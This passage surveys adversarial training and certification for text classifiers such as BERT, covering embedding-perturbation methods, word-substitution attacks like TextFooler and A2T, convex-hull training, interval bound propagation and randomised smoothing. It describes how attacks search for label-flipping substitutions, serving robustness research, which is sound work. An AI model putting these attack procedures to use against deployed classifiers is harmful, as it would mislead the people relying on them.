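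Stricter filters remove many label-changing texts but also remove valid ones. Hauser and colleagues found that readers accepted some substitutions with similarity scores below the thresholds Morris and colleagues chose. Training only on the strictly filtered set excludes those substitutions, and the TRADES bound for that set does not cover them.

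## Perturbing word embeddings instead of words

Perturbing embeddings avoids the need for lists of substitute words, in which one bad entry can reverse the correct label. Researchers have trained text classifiers and masked-word models this way since 2016. The method often raises accuracy on unperturbed inputs, which adversarial training on images usually lowers. However, it gives little protection against word substitutions.

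### The first text classifiers

Miyato and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. Let $s$ be the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long vector. Their adversarial version minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y\,|\,s)-\log p_\theta(y\,|\,s+r),\qquad r=-\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p_\theta(y\,|\,s).$$

A single gradient step gives the perturbation $r$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the combined movement of all the word embeddings. A second version replaces the label-based term with the penalty from virtual adversarial training, so the model can also learn from unlabelled texts.

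Training could make the embeddings so long that a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ would hardly matter. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalize the embeddings so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 over the words of the training text.

Their aim was a lower natural error, and they describe the method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, later repeated the main experiment with their own code. Both teams trained on IMDB film reviews, some labelled and some not, and measured natural error:

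| Perturbation during training | Miyato and colleagues | Sato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.39% | 7.05% |
| Random, labelled reviews only | 7.20% | 6.74% |
| Adversarial, labelled reviews only | 6.21% | 6.12% |
| Random, all reviews | 6.78% | 6.44% |
| Virtual adversarial, all reviews | 5.91% | 5.69% |

The search for a damaging direction clearly helped here, since random noise gave a smaller gain in every comparison. Results were less consistent on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of single sentences from reviews. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. They suspect that the penalty on the unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 short labelled texts. In Sato and colleagues' experiments, the error on the same dataset fell from 17.36% to 14.26%.

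### Perturbations that point towards real words

A perturbed embedding is hard to interpret because it usually points towards no word in particular. Sato and colleagues therefore restricted the directions. For a word with embedding $w$, they take the ten nearest words $w_k$ and build the perturbation from the directions that lead to them:

$$r=\sum_k\alpha_k\,\frac{w_k-w}{\|w_k-w\|_2}.$$

The attack sets the weights $\alpha_k$, up to a total size $\varepsilon$, to raise the loss on the label. Training then minimises the clean loss plus the perturbed loss, as before. The restriction did not hurt accuracy on IMDB, where the error was 6.08% with the restriction and 6.12% without it. It lowered the error on Rotten Tomatoes from 15.84% to 14.24%, but raised it from 0.92% to 0.99% on DBpedia, where the task is to sort Wikipedia pages by topic.

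Moving an embedding towards another word can also make the original label wrong. In one positive review, the attack moved "better" towards "worse", and training taught the model to keep answering "positive". That answer is reasonable after a short step, but wrong if the embedding reaches "worse".

Barham and Feizi (2019) point out in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* that Sato and colleagues' weights can be negative, so a word can also move away from its neighbours. Barham and Feizi's method moves only the quarter of the words with the largest perturbations, each towards a single neighbour. This gave an error of 6.46% on IMDB, compared with 6.42% for both earlier methods and 7.31% without perturbation. They also noticed that, at the best settings for all three methods, a perturbed vector still tended to be closest to its original word.

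### What a ball around a word contains

A small example shows why the size of the perturbation matters. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, with "good" at $(1,2)$, "great" at $(1.6,2.8)$, "bad" at $(2.2,1.1)$ and "excellent" at $(-0.2,3.6)$. The distances from "good" are 1 to "great", 1.5 to "bad" and 2 to "excellent". This order is realistic, since "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" in Miyato and colleagues' ordinary model, ahead of "excellent".

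A ball of radius 0.5 around "good" contains no other word. At radius 1.2 it also contains "great", and at 1.6 it contains "bad" too. Any ball around "good" that is large enough to include "excellent" also includes "bad".

Robustness conflicts with accuracy well before the ball around "good" is large enough to contain "bad". The two words are 1.5 apart, so balls of radius 0.8 around "a good film" and "a bad film" overlap. A classifier that keeps the same answer throughout each ball must give both sentences the same answer, so an accurate classifier can be robust around both only up to a radius of 0.75. At that radius, the ball around "good" does not yet contain "great".

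Robustness over a ball thus implies something about a real substitution in two cases:

- The ball contains the new word's embedding. The classifier then gives the same answer after the substitution.
- The balls around the two sentences touch or overlap, and the classifier is robust on both. For "good" and "great", a radius of 0.5 is enough, but someone has to check the second ball too.

If the radius is smaller than the distance from "good" to "great", a stable score within it doesn't limit how much the score can change at "great". A network's score could stay at $+2$ everywhere within 0.4 of "good" and still fall to $-1$ at "great". If the score were a linear function of the embedding, a change of at most 0.1 within a radius of 0.1 would mean a change of at most 1 at "great". This bound may not hold for real networks, because their scores can be nonlinear over the distance between two words.

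The balls in these experiments are small by this standard. Miyato and colleagues' embeddings for IMDB have 256 coordinates with variance 1, so a typical one has length about 16. At that length, the similarity they report for "good" and "bad" in the ordinary model implies a distance of about 13.6 between the two words. Both versions of the training worked well with $\varepsilon=5$. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, moves each word by about 0.32. Even if it were applied entirely to "good", it would cover little more than a third of the distance to "bad".

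Adversarial training can also change the distances between word embeddings. It moved "bad" from third to nineteenth among the nearest neighbours of "good", and "good" from fourth to thirty-sixth among those of "bad". Random noise had almost no effect on the distance between the two words. Adversarial training therefore makes the embeddings better suited to the task, even though none of the perturbations it allows reaches another word's embedding.

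### FreeLB and SMART

In 2019, two groups brought the idea to the fine-tuning of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder trained on much more text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, wanted to reduce the waste in PGD. An attack with $K$ steps computes $K$ gradients but normally trains the model only on the final perturbation. Each of those computations can also supply a gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. FreeLB averages these weight gradients and updates the model once, which approximately minimises

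$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta\in I_t}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of text embeddings, and $I_t$ is the set of perturbations within the overall limit $\varepsilon$ that $t$ steps can reach from a random start. This is Mądry-style training that uses the label as the reference and averages the loss over growing search regions.

FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. Fine-tuning usually switches off random parts of the network at each pass, a technique called dropout, so successive attack steps would target different networks. Keeping the same parts off during all the steps raised FreeLB's accuracy on RTE, a small test of logical inference, from 87.1% to 88.1%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

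An adversary that perturbs embeddings and one that substitutes words can each reach points that the other cannot. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary "strictly stronger" because it can reach embeddings that no text produces, but that would be true only if the ball of allowed perturbations also contained every permitted substitution. In one analysis, they used a radius equal to 1% of the length of the text's embeddings concatenated into one vector. In a sentence of 20 words with equally long embeddings, a single word's embedding could then move by at most 4.5% of its own length, whereas a word substitution replaces the whole embedding.

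Their own measurements suggest that such balls contain few damaging perturbations. For each RTE example, they chose a ball in which the FreeLB model was always right, then searched it with 2,000 steps of PGD. The median rise in the loss was 0.0003 for the FreeLB model and only 0.0005 for an ordinary model.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used a consistency term instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda_s\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_s\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),f_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

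For classification, $\ell_s$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Jiang and colleagues cite TRADES as an earlier use of the same penalty. Their $\lambda_s$, set to 1, 3 or 5, corresponds to $1/\lambda$ in TRADES. SMART also penalises the difference between the new model's predictions and those of the model one step earlier, so that fine-tuning does not change the pretrained model too abruptly. With both penalties, BERT's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a much larger inference test.

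### ALUM

FreeLB and SMART both need labelled tasks. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the consistency term into pretraining, where the text supplies its own targets. Their method, ALUM, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

In pretraining, $x$ contains the embeddings of a text with some words hidden, $y$ is a hidden word, and $f_\theta(x)$ gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The objective is the multi-class TRADES objective with the hidden word in place of the label and $\alpha$ in place of $1/\lambda$.

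Liu and colleagues chose to measure the damage against the model's own clean prediction, rather than against the hidden word as FreeLB does with labels, because the hidden word is often only one of several good answers. In "The ___ bird catches the worm", the original word may be "early", but "hungry" also makes sense. Suppose the model gives "early" a probability of 0.6 and "hungry" 0.3, and the perturbation changes neither. The consistency term is then effectively zero. A term based on the hidden word would still be $-\ln0.6\approx0.51$, and reducing it would mean taking probability away from "hungry". If that term had a large weight, training would mostly suppress legitimate alternatives.

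Liu and colleagues report that the model's own prediction worked better, especially with noisy labels. They also found that pretraining benefited from a larger $\alpha$, which supports the explanation only indirectly.

A training step goes as follows:

1. As in TRADES, start the search with a little Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.00001 and added to the embeddings.
2. Take one gradient step, with a step size of 0.001, to increase the difference between the clean and perturbed predictions.
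3. Clip every coordinate so that it lies within 0.00001 of its original value.
4. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary loss plus ten times the consistency term. In fine-tuning, the weight is 1 instead of 10.

Another word lies inside this perturbation set only if its own embedding is within 0.00001 of the original word's embedding in all 768 coordinates. The set is therefore very unlikely to contain any other word, including a synonym or antonym.

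Liu and colleagues trained BERT on Wikipedia for one million steps and used ALUM only in the second half. Adversarial steps take longer, so they also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about the same time. They then fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way:

| Model | SQuAD v1.1 (F1) | SQuAD v2.0 (F1) | Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | ANLI test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 54.0 | 47.4% |
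| BERT, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 47.8% |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 60.4 | 50.1% |

In SQuAD, a model answers questions about a passage, and F1 measures how much its answer overlaps with the correct one. Longer training accounts for about half of ALUM's gain on SQuAD v1.1, but much less of its gain on the harder tests.

Another 100,000 steps of pretraining with ALUM also improved RoBERTa-large. The resulting model scored 57.0% on the ANLI test set, compared with 49.7% for the original, though the 49.7% comes from a separate experiment in the paper that introduced ANLI. On the development set, the difference was smaller, 57.7% to 53.7%. Extra training alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement, since continuing RoBERTa's ordinary pretraining gave no real gain on MNLI or on a sentiment task.

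"Adversarial" means something different in these dataset names than in adversarial training. People wrote the ANLI examples to fool earlier models, and Adversarial SQuAD adds distracting sentences to the passages. Both are fixed sets of hard questions, and nobody searched for the changes that would harm ALUM most, so its scores on them do not measure robust error. Liu and colleagues motivate their work with a TextFooler attack that cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%, but they test robustness only on fixed datasets.

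The TRADES theorem does not provide the missing guarantee either, because ALUM predicts a word from a whole vocabulary and takes only one gradient step. Even an extended theorem would limit only how often a tiny change to the embeddings makes the model predict a hidden word incorrectly, and would not cover replaced words or later tasks.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, compared several ways of continuing BERT's pretraining for the same number of steps. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, ordinary pretraining led to an accuracy of 42.6%, FreeLB to 42.7% and adversarial training with PGD to 43.1%. They suspect that such attacks mainly fool the output layer, which developers discard after pretraining. Their own method, CreAT, looks for a perturbation that also changes the encoder's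 representation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x+\delta)\big)-\tau\,\mathrm{sim}\big(h(x),h(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $q$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the encoder's output, and $\tau$ sets the weight of the second term. CreAT reached 43.8%. Equal steps favour the adversarial methods, because each of their steps takes more computation.

### Attacks with real words

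Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, tested whether this training protects a model when an attacker replaces words. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews in several ways and attacked each model with four word-substitution methods, including TextFooler and BAE. Both embedding methods took three PGD steps within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.003. One measured the damage against the label, and the other used a consistency term like that of TRADES. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks, where lower is better, along with natural accuracy:

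| Training | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Accuracy, MR | Accuracy, IMDB | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | 79 |
| Back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 211 |
| Word substitutions (A2T) | 56.1% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 92.6% | 1,601 |
| Word substitutions (BERT-Attack) | 56.1% | 52.6% | 84.6% | 92.6% | 1,495 |
| Embeddings, label as reference | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 158 |
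| Embeddings, consistency term | 61.5% | 71.4% | 86.5% | 93.2% | 163 |

On MR, the embedding methods gave the best accuracy but almost no protection against the attacks, and on IMDB they made the attacks more successful. Training on substituted words gave more protection, as expected when training resembles the attack, but it lowered accuracy and took about ten times as long. Back-translation, which adds copies of the training texts translated into another language and back, did best on IMDB without any adversarial search.

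The effect of embedding training varied widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. Embedding training with the label as reference cut the success rate of the A2T attack on IMDB from 59.5% to 43.0%, but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7%. Many TextFooler substitutions change the meaning of a sentence, so these rates overstate the number of genuine errors. But this problem affects every row of the table, so it cannot explain why a model trained on perturbed embeddings did worse against TextFooler than an ordinary one.

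The consistency term also had mixed effects on accuracy. A model trained with it on MR classified 81.8% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 87.1% for ordinary training and 88.2% for the label-based version. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the consistency version's poor robustness to noisy sentiment labels. This explanation is hard to reconcile with ALUM, where noisy targets were the reason for using a consistency term.

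### Why accuracy rises in text

Accuracy rises less consistently than the early results suggested. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with FreeLB, SMART and plain PGD training, and all three gained about one point on MNLI. On five other tasks, including reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning, the average score was 56.3 with ordinary training, 56.4 with FreeLB, 56.2 with SMART and 55.5 with PGD. An explanation therefore has to cover why some tasks don't improve, as well as why the results differ from those for images.

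Liu and colleagues hypothesize that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to real data than perturbed pixels do. Earlier work on images had found that such "on-manifold" perturbations help accuracy. There is little evidence for this hypothesis. Barham and Feizi measured how well a language model could predict perturbed reviews, using perplexity, which is lower for more natural text. The original reviews scored 117.9, those perturbed with Miyato and colleagues' method 122.5, and those perturbed with Barham and Feizi's own method 119.0. They conclude that more realistic examples work better, but their more natural perturbations gave a slightly higher error. Sato and colleagues' gains on Rotten Tomatoes fit the hypothesis better, but their DBpedia result does not.

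Smoothing has more support. A large pretrained model can easily overfit a small labelled dataset, and a penalty on abrupt changes in its output limits this. SMART's largest gains were on RTE, CoLA (a test of grammar) and MRPC (a test of paraphrase), which all have fewer than 10,000 training examples. For example, in a linear model with output $w\cdot x$, the worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes the output by $\varepsilon\|w\|$, so a squared consistency penalty equals $\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2$. Minimising this penalty shrinks the weights, which is a standard remedy for overfitting.

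Adversarial training smooths image classifiers too, so smoothing alone cannot explain the contrast between images and text. The size of the perturbation set probably matters. With perturbations of up to 8/255, an image classifier must give up features that are useful but easy to disturb, and some attacked images no longer fit their labels. A ball that contains no other word's embedding constrains the model much less, which would explain both the higher accuracy and the poor protection against word substitutions. However, virtual adversarial training lowered natural error on CIFAR-10 with perturbations that nearly destroyed the images. Labels were scarce in that experiment, as they are in many text tasks, so the amount of labelled data may matter more than whether the inputs are text or images.

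If smoothing is the cause, random noise might do the same job without any search. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) introduced R3F, a method that uses noise in this way, and reports better results than FreeLB and SMART at a lower cost. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) relied on that finding and left the two adversarial methods out of its own comparison, so it does not count as a second test. Wu and colleagues did run one, on MNLI, a dialogue task and a commonsense task:

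| Fine-tuning of BERT | MNLI | DREAM (dialogue) | AlphaNLI (commonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Random noise | 84.1% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Adversarial | 85.2% | 64.0% | 64.9% |
| CreAT | 85.3% | 66.4% | 67.1% |

The search helped on MNLI but made little difference on DREAM and none on AlphaNLI. Wu and colleagues consider the source of the gains unresolved.

The linear model may partly explain how noise could fail in one experiment and succeed in another. In $d$ dimensions, a random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ gives an average penalty of $\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2/d$, which is $d$ times smaller than the adversarial penalty. An average IMDB review in Miyato and colleagues' model has about 61,000 dimensions, so noise would need to be nearly 250 times as long to have the same effect, unless the penalty had a larger weight. Whether noise matches an adversarial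 search may therefore depend on how carefully the experimenter tunes it. This explanation can only be partial, because networks are not linear and very long noise would have other effects.

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also reports a faster substitute for the search, in a competition system for separating the logical form of an argument from its content. A version with FreeLB and one with a simpler KL penalty both scored 57.53. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model, because the repeated passes took too long.

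## Training and certifying against word and character changes

Training on perturbed embeddings prepares a model poorly for an attacker who edits the text itself, so the obvious remedy is to train on edited text too. The inner maximisation then becomes a search through a finite set of texts, usually too many to list. Some methods search a small part of the set, while others enclose it in a continuous region, where they can use gradients or interval arithmetic. A defender also has to test whether the robustness holds against attacks that training did not use, because a real attacker can choose a different search algorithm or word list.

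### Searching for damaging substitutions

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") to make the search cheap enough for training. It attacks a text as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the true label with respect to every word's embedding. Rank the words by the sum of the absolute values in their gradients.
2. For the top-ranked word, look up the nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors, which A2T stores in advance.
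3. Reject alternatives that are a different part of speech, or that change the sentence too much according to DistilBERT, a small encoder trained to compare sentences.
4. Make the most damaging of the remaining substitutions and go on to the next word, until the model's answer changes or the words run out.

Suppose the gradient in "good film" is $(-2,0.5)$ for "good" and $(0.3,0.1)$ for "film". The absolute values sum to 2.5 and 0.4, so A2T tries to replace "good" first. The search is greedy and never goes back to look for two substitutions that do damage only in combination.

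A2T is faster than TextFooler mostly because it uses gradients to rank words. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one and running the model again, which can take hundreds of runs for a long review. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Switching it to gradient ranking cut this to 8,760 seconds, and A2T, which also uses a smaller sentence encoder, took 5,988 seconds.

Even this attack is too slow to run on every text before every weight update, so A2T trains for one ordinary pass over the data and then three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass, it attacks texts until the number of successful examples reaches 20% of the training set size, then adds those examples to the training data with their original labels. The loss gives clean and attacked texts equal weight. Attacking a larger share of the data did not make the model more robust.

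### A2T against other attacks

On IMDB, A2T training cut the success rate of the A2T attack on BERT from 42.9% to 12.7%, and natural accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.5%. Yoo and Qi then tried four attacks that training had not used. Each cell gives the attack's success rate against ordinary BERT, then against the A2T-trained model:

| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI (logical inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
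| TextFooler | 85.0% / 66.0% | 55.9% / 57.9% | 91.6% / 90.6% | 97.5% / 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% / 46.7% | 37.8% / 34.4% | 52.6% / 51.5% | 76.7% / 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% / 70.9% | 67.9% / 65.4% | 82.1% / 80.4% | 98.5% / 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% / 16.5% | 40.3% / 26.4% | 81.6% / 73.2% | 92.1% / 89.1% |

The protection carries over well on IMDB but only slightly on the short texts of MR and SNLI. Altinisik and colleagues found that A2T training gave little protection even on IMDB.

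A defence can withstand nearly all of a fixed set of adversarial texts and still fail most of the time against an attacker who adapts to it. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 IMDB texts with which TextFooler had fooled ordinary BERT, and the A2T-trained model classified 94.0% of them correctly. When TextFooler attacked the trained model itself, it succeeded 66.0% of the time.

The source of the substitutes also matters. A variant of A2T that takes them from BERT's predictions lowered natural accuracy on all four datasets, and TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose to 67.7%. Yoo and Qi think BERT often proposes words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. If so, training attached wrong labels to many texts.

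### Consistency or the true label

A2T trains the model to give attacked texts their true label, whereas TRADES would train it to repeat its own clean prediction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, compared the two approaches on real substitutions. They wanted fresh adversarial texts for the current weights throughout training, so they needed an even faster attack. Theirs estimates the effect of replacing a word with embedding $w$ by one with embedding $w'$ as

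$$(w'-w)\cdot\nabla_w L.$$

In "good film", suppose that "great" differs from "good" by $(0.6,0.8)$ and "decent" by $(-0.5,0.2)$. With the gradient $(-2,0.5)$, the estimated change in loss is $-0.8$ for "great" and $1.1$ for "decent", so the attack picks "decent". One gradient computation covers every alternative for every word, which made the attack about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier one. The estimates rely on the loss being roughly linear all the way from one word to the next.

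On AG's News, a set of news articles in four topics, switching from standard adversarial training to TRADES made the results worse. A different use of consistency did help. Adversarial logit pairing keeps the true label on both texts and adds a penalty on the distance between the two outputs:

$$\tfrac12L(x,y)+\tfrac12L(x_{\text{adv}},y)+\tfrac12\|F(x)-F(x_{\text{adv}})\|,$$

where $F$ gives the class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Consistency was therefore useful as an addition to the true label and harmful as a replacement for it. One possible reason is that the TRADES penalty copies a wrong or hesitant clean prediction onto the attacked text, while the label corrects it. Wang and colleagues used small convolutional and recurrent networks, so the result may not hold for large pretrained models.

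*Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness* (Zhao and Mao, 2023) introduces GenerAT, which hides some of a text's tokens and has a small language model fill the gaps, guided by the classifier's gradient. GenerAT penalises the KL divergence, in both directions, between predictions on the clean and altered texts. It also trains the model to detect which tokens have changed. On AdvGLUE, a collection of human-checked texts from 14 kinds of attack, DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 436 million parameters, scored 66.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the altered texts and the KL penalty raised this to 71.1%, and adding the detection task raised it to 80.1%.

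Zhao and Mao added the texts and the penalty together, so their results don't show how much the penalty contributed, or whether true labels on the same texts would have worked better. AdvGLUE is also a fixed collection, so it has the weakness that A2T's old adversarial texts revealed.

*Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) extends the way TRADES splits robust error from classification to a search engine's ranking model. Natural error covers documents that the model ranks wrongly, and boundary error covers correctly ranked documents that a word substitution can move up or down.

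### Training over the convex hull

Gradient methods need a continuous region, but a ball fits a set of synonyms poorly. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the ball around "good" that reaches "excellent" has an area of 12.6 and also contains "bad". The smallest axis-aligned box containing "good" at $(1,2)$, "great" at $(1.6,2.8)$ and "excellent" at $(-0.2,3.6)$ has an area of 2.88. The triangle with these three words as corners has an area of 0.96 and excludes "bad".

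The triangle is the convex hull of the three words' vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Every point in it is a weighted average of those vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A model that gives the same answer throughout the hull gives that answer for each synonym. The hull also contains points that correspond to no word, such as the midpoint between "good" and "excellent", so being robust over the whole hull is a stricter requirement than being robust to the listed words.

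Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, search the hull by adjusting the weights. A softmax keeps the weights valid, so their method, ASCC, never has to project a point back into the region as PGD does. With $v(x)$ for the clean embeddings and $\hat v(x)$ for embeddings chosen from the hulls, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p(y\,|\,v(x))+\beta\max_{\hat v}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,v(x))\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,\hat v(x))\big)\Big],$$

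with $\beta=4$. This is the TRADES objective with hulls as the perturbation set. During the search, ASCC also penalises weights that spread over many words, which pushes each point towards a real substitute. On a convolutional network, this extra penalty raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%.

The table shows results for a recurrent network on IMDB. "Genetic" is an attack that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate texts:

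| Region used in training | Natural accuracy | Under Genetic | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box, with interval bounds | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

Neither attack resembles the search that ASCC uses in training, so its robustness carries over to other algorithms. But the attacks drew their substitutes from the same lists used to build the hulls, so the experiment does not test unfamiliar words. It also does not compare a consistency penalty with a loss on the true label, because Dong and colleagues gave the KL penalty to all the adversarial training methods. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the Genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered natural accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

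Much of ASCC's robustness comes from the word vectors it learns. Dong and colleagues froze these vectors and trained a new recurrent network on them in the ordinary way. This network scored 73.4% under the Genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for a network with standard vectors.

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), introduced in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2020), reduces natural accuracy less. It starts from random points in the hull, moves them in the direction that raises the loss, and trains the model on every point along the way. At test time, the model classifies 16 random points around the text it receives and combines the predictions. If an attacker has changed "film" to "movie", these points come from the synonyms of "movie", so the training hull also includes synonyms of synonyms. Without these, accuracy under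 the Genetic attack fell by 45 percentage points.

With DNE, a recurrent network had 88.2% natural accuracy on IMDB and 77.2% accuracy under the Genetic attack. For BERT on SNLI, the figures were 89.3% and 61.6%. The choice of attack matters when comparing defences. A simpler defence, which swaps words for random synonyms and combines the predictions, beat DNE on SNLI under the PWWS attack, 72.7% to 71.7%, but its accuracy fell to 27.0% under the Genetic attack.

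### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation gives a guarantee, unlike the searches described so far. It works layer by layer, calculating a range that must contain each value the network computes, whatever the attacker chooses.

Take the review "good film", in which an attacker may change "good" to "fine" and "film" to "movie". The vectors are $(2,1)$ for "good", $(1,2)$ for "fine", $(0,1)$ for "film" and $(1,0)$ for "movie". The classifier adds the two words' vectors to get $x=(x_1,x_2)$ and then computes

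$$h_1=\max(x_1+x_2-1,\,0),\qquad h_2=\max(x_1-x_2,\,0),\qquad \text{score}=h_1-h_2.$$

A positive score means a positive review.

1. **Put each word in a box.** Both coordinates of the first word lie between 1 and 2, and both coordinates of the second lie between 0 and 1.
2. **Add the boxes.** Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 1 and 3.
3. **Pass the ranges through the linear part.** The smallest value of $x_1+x_2-1$ is $1+1-1=1$ and the largest is 5. For $x_1-x_2$, the smallest value pairs the low end of $x_1$ with the high end of $x_2$, so the range is $-2$ to 2.
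4. **Apply the maximum with zero to both ends.** This gives 1 to 5 for $h_1$ and 0 to 2 for $h_2$.
5. **Compute the range of the score.** Its lower end is $1-2=-1$ and its upper end is 5.

The range includes negative scores, so there is no certificate. The classifier is in fact robust, since "good movie" scores 1 and the other three texts score 3, all positive, but the bound is too loose to prove it. The lower end of the range combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x=(1,1)$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x=(3,1)$, even though no text gives both values.

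Training can tighten the bound. If it changes the weight on $h_2$ from $-1$ to $-0.4$, the lowest possible score becomes $1-0.8=0.2$. All four texts are then certified, and the upper limit on the logistic loss (with natural logarithms) falls from 1.31 to 0.60.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) train directly on this upper limit in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Their objective is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the limit, both measured against the true label. Training starts with tiny boxes and expands them to full size. The network also learns a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit tightly into boxes. Without this layer, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the development data.

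They tested convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ permitted versions:

| Training | Accuracy under the Genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation, four random versions per review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns, because the attack can miss damaging texts and the certificate can fail to verify robust ones. The columns differ by less than a point for the interval-trained network. For the others, the certificate is almost useless, as it was for the first version of the "good film" classifier.

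The certificate rules out any damaging text made by swapping words within the lists, so it also holds against unfamiliar attacks that use only those swaps. It does not cover words missing from the lists, inserted words or typing errors.

### What certification costs

Natural accuracy fell from 89% with ordinary training to 81% with interval bounds. The certified network reached only 86% on its own training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. Each training pass took two to four times as long as usual. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with over three hours for the Genetic attack.

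A developer could get certificates automatically by giving all linked synonyms the same vector, but this would also group words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours would merge 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Dong and colleagues tried grouping synonyms anyway and got 71.3% for both natural and robust accuracy.

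Transformers are harder to certify because attention makes the interval bounds even looser. Suppose a model attends to two words whose attention scores each lie between 0 and 1. The softmax gives each word a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. The two weights must add up to 1, but the intervals allow both to be 0.73 at once. Computing the scores also loosens the bounds, because each score is a product of two uncertain vectors. If two factors are always equal and lie between $-1$ and 1, their product is never negative, but interval arithmetic allows $-1$. The excess width carries over from each layer to the next, and BERT has at least 12 layers. Jia and colleagues saw a milder form of this in recurrent networks, where certified accuracy was 63.0%. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues left the entry for interval training of BERT blank because it was still unclear whether the method would work.

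### Certificates from random masking and deletion

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and takes the majority label. If a small change to the text can shift only a few votes, a large enough majority certifies that no such change can alter the result.

Random masking is a simple case. Suppose the defender shows the model 4 random words of a 40-word text and hides the rest. If an attacker has replaced two words, the chance that neither is visible is

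$$\frac{36\times35}{40\times39}\approx0.81.$$

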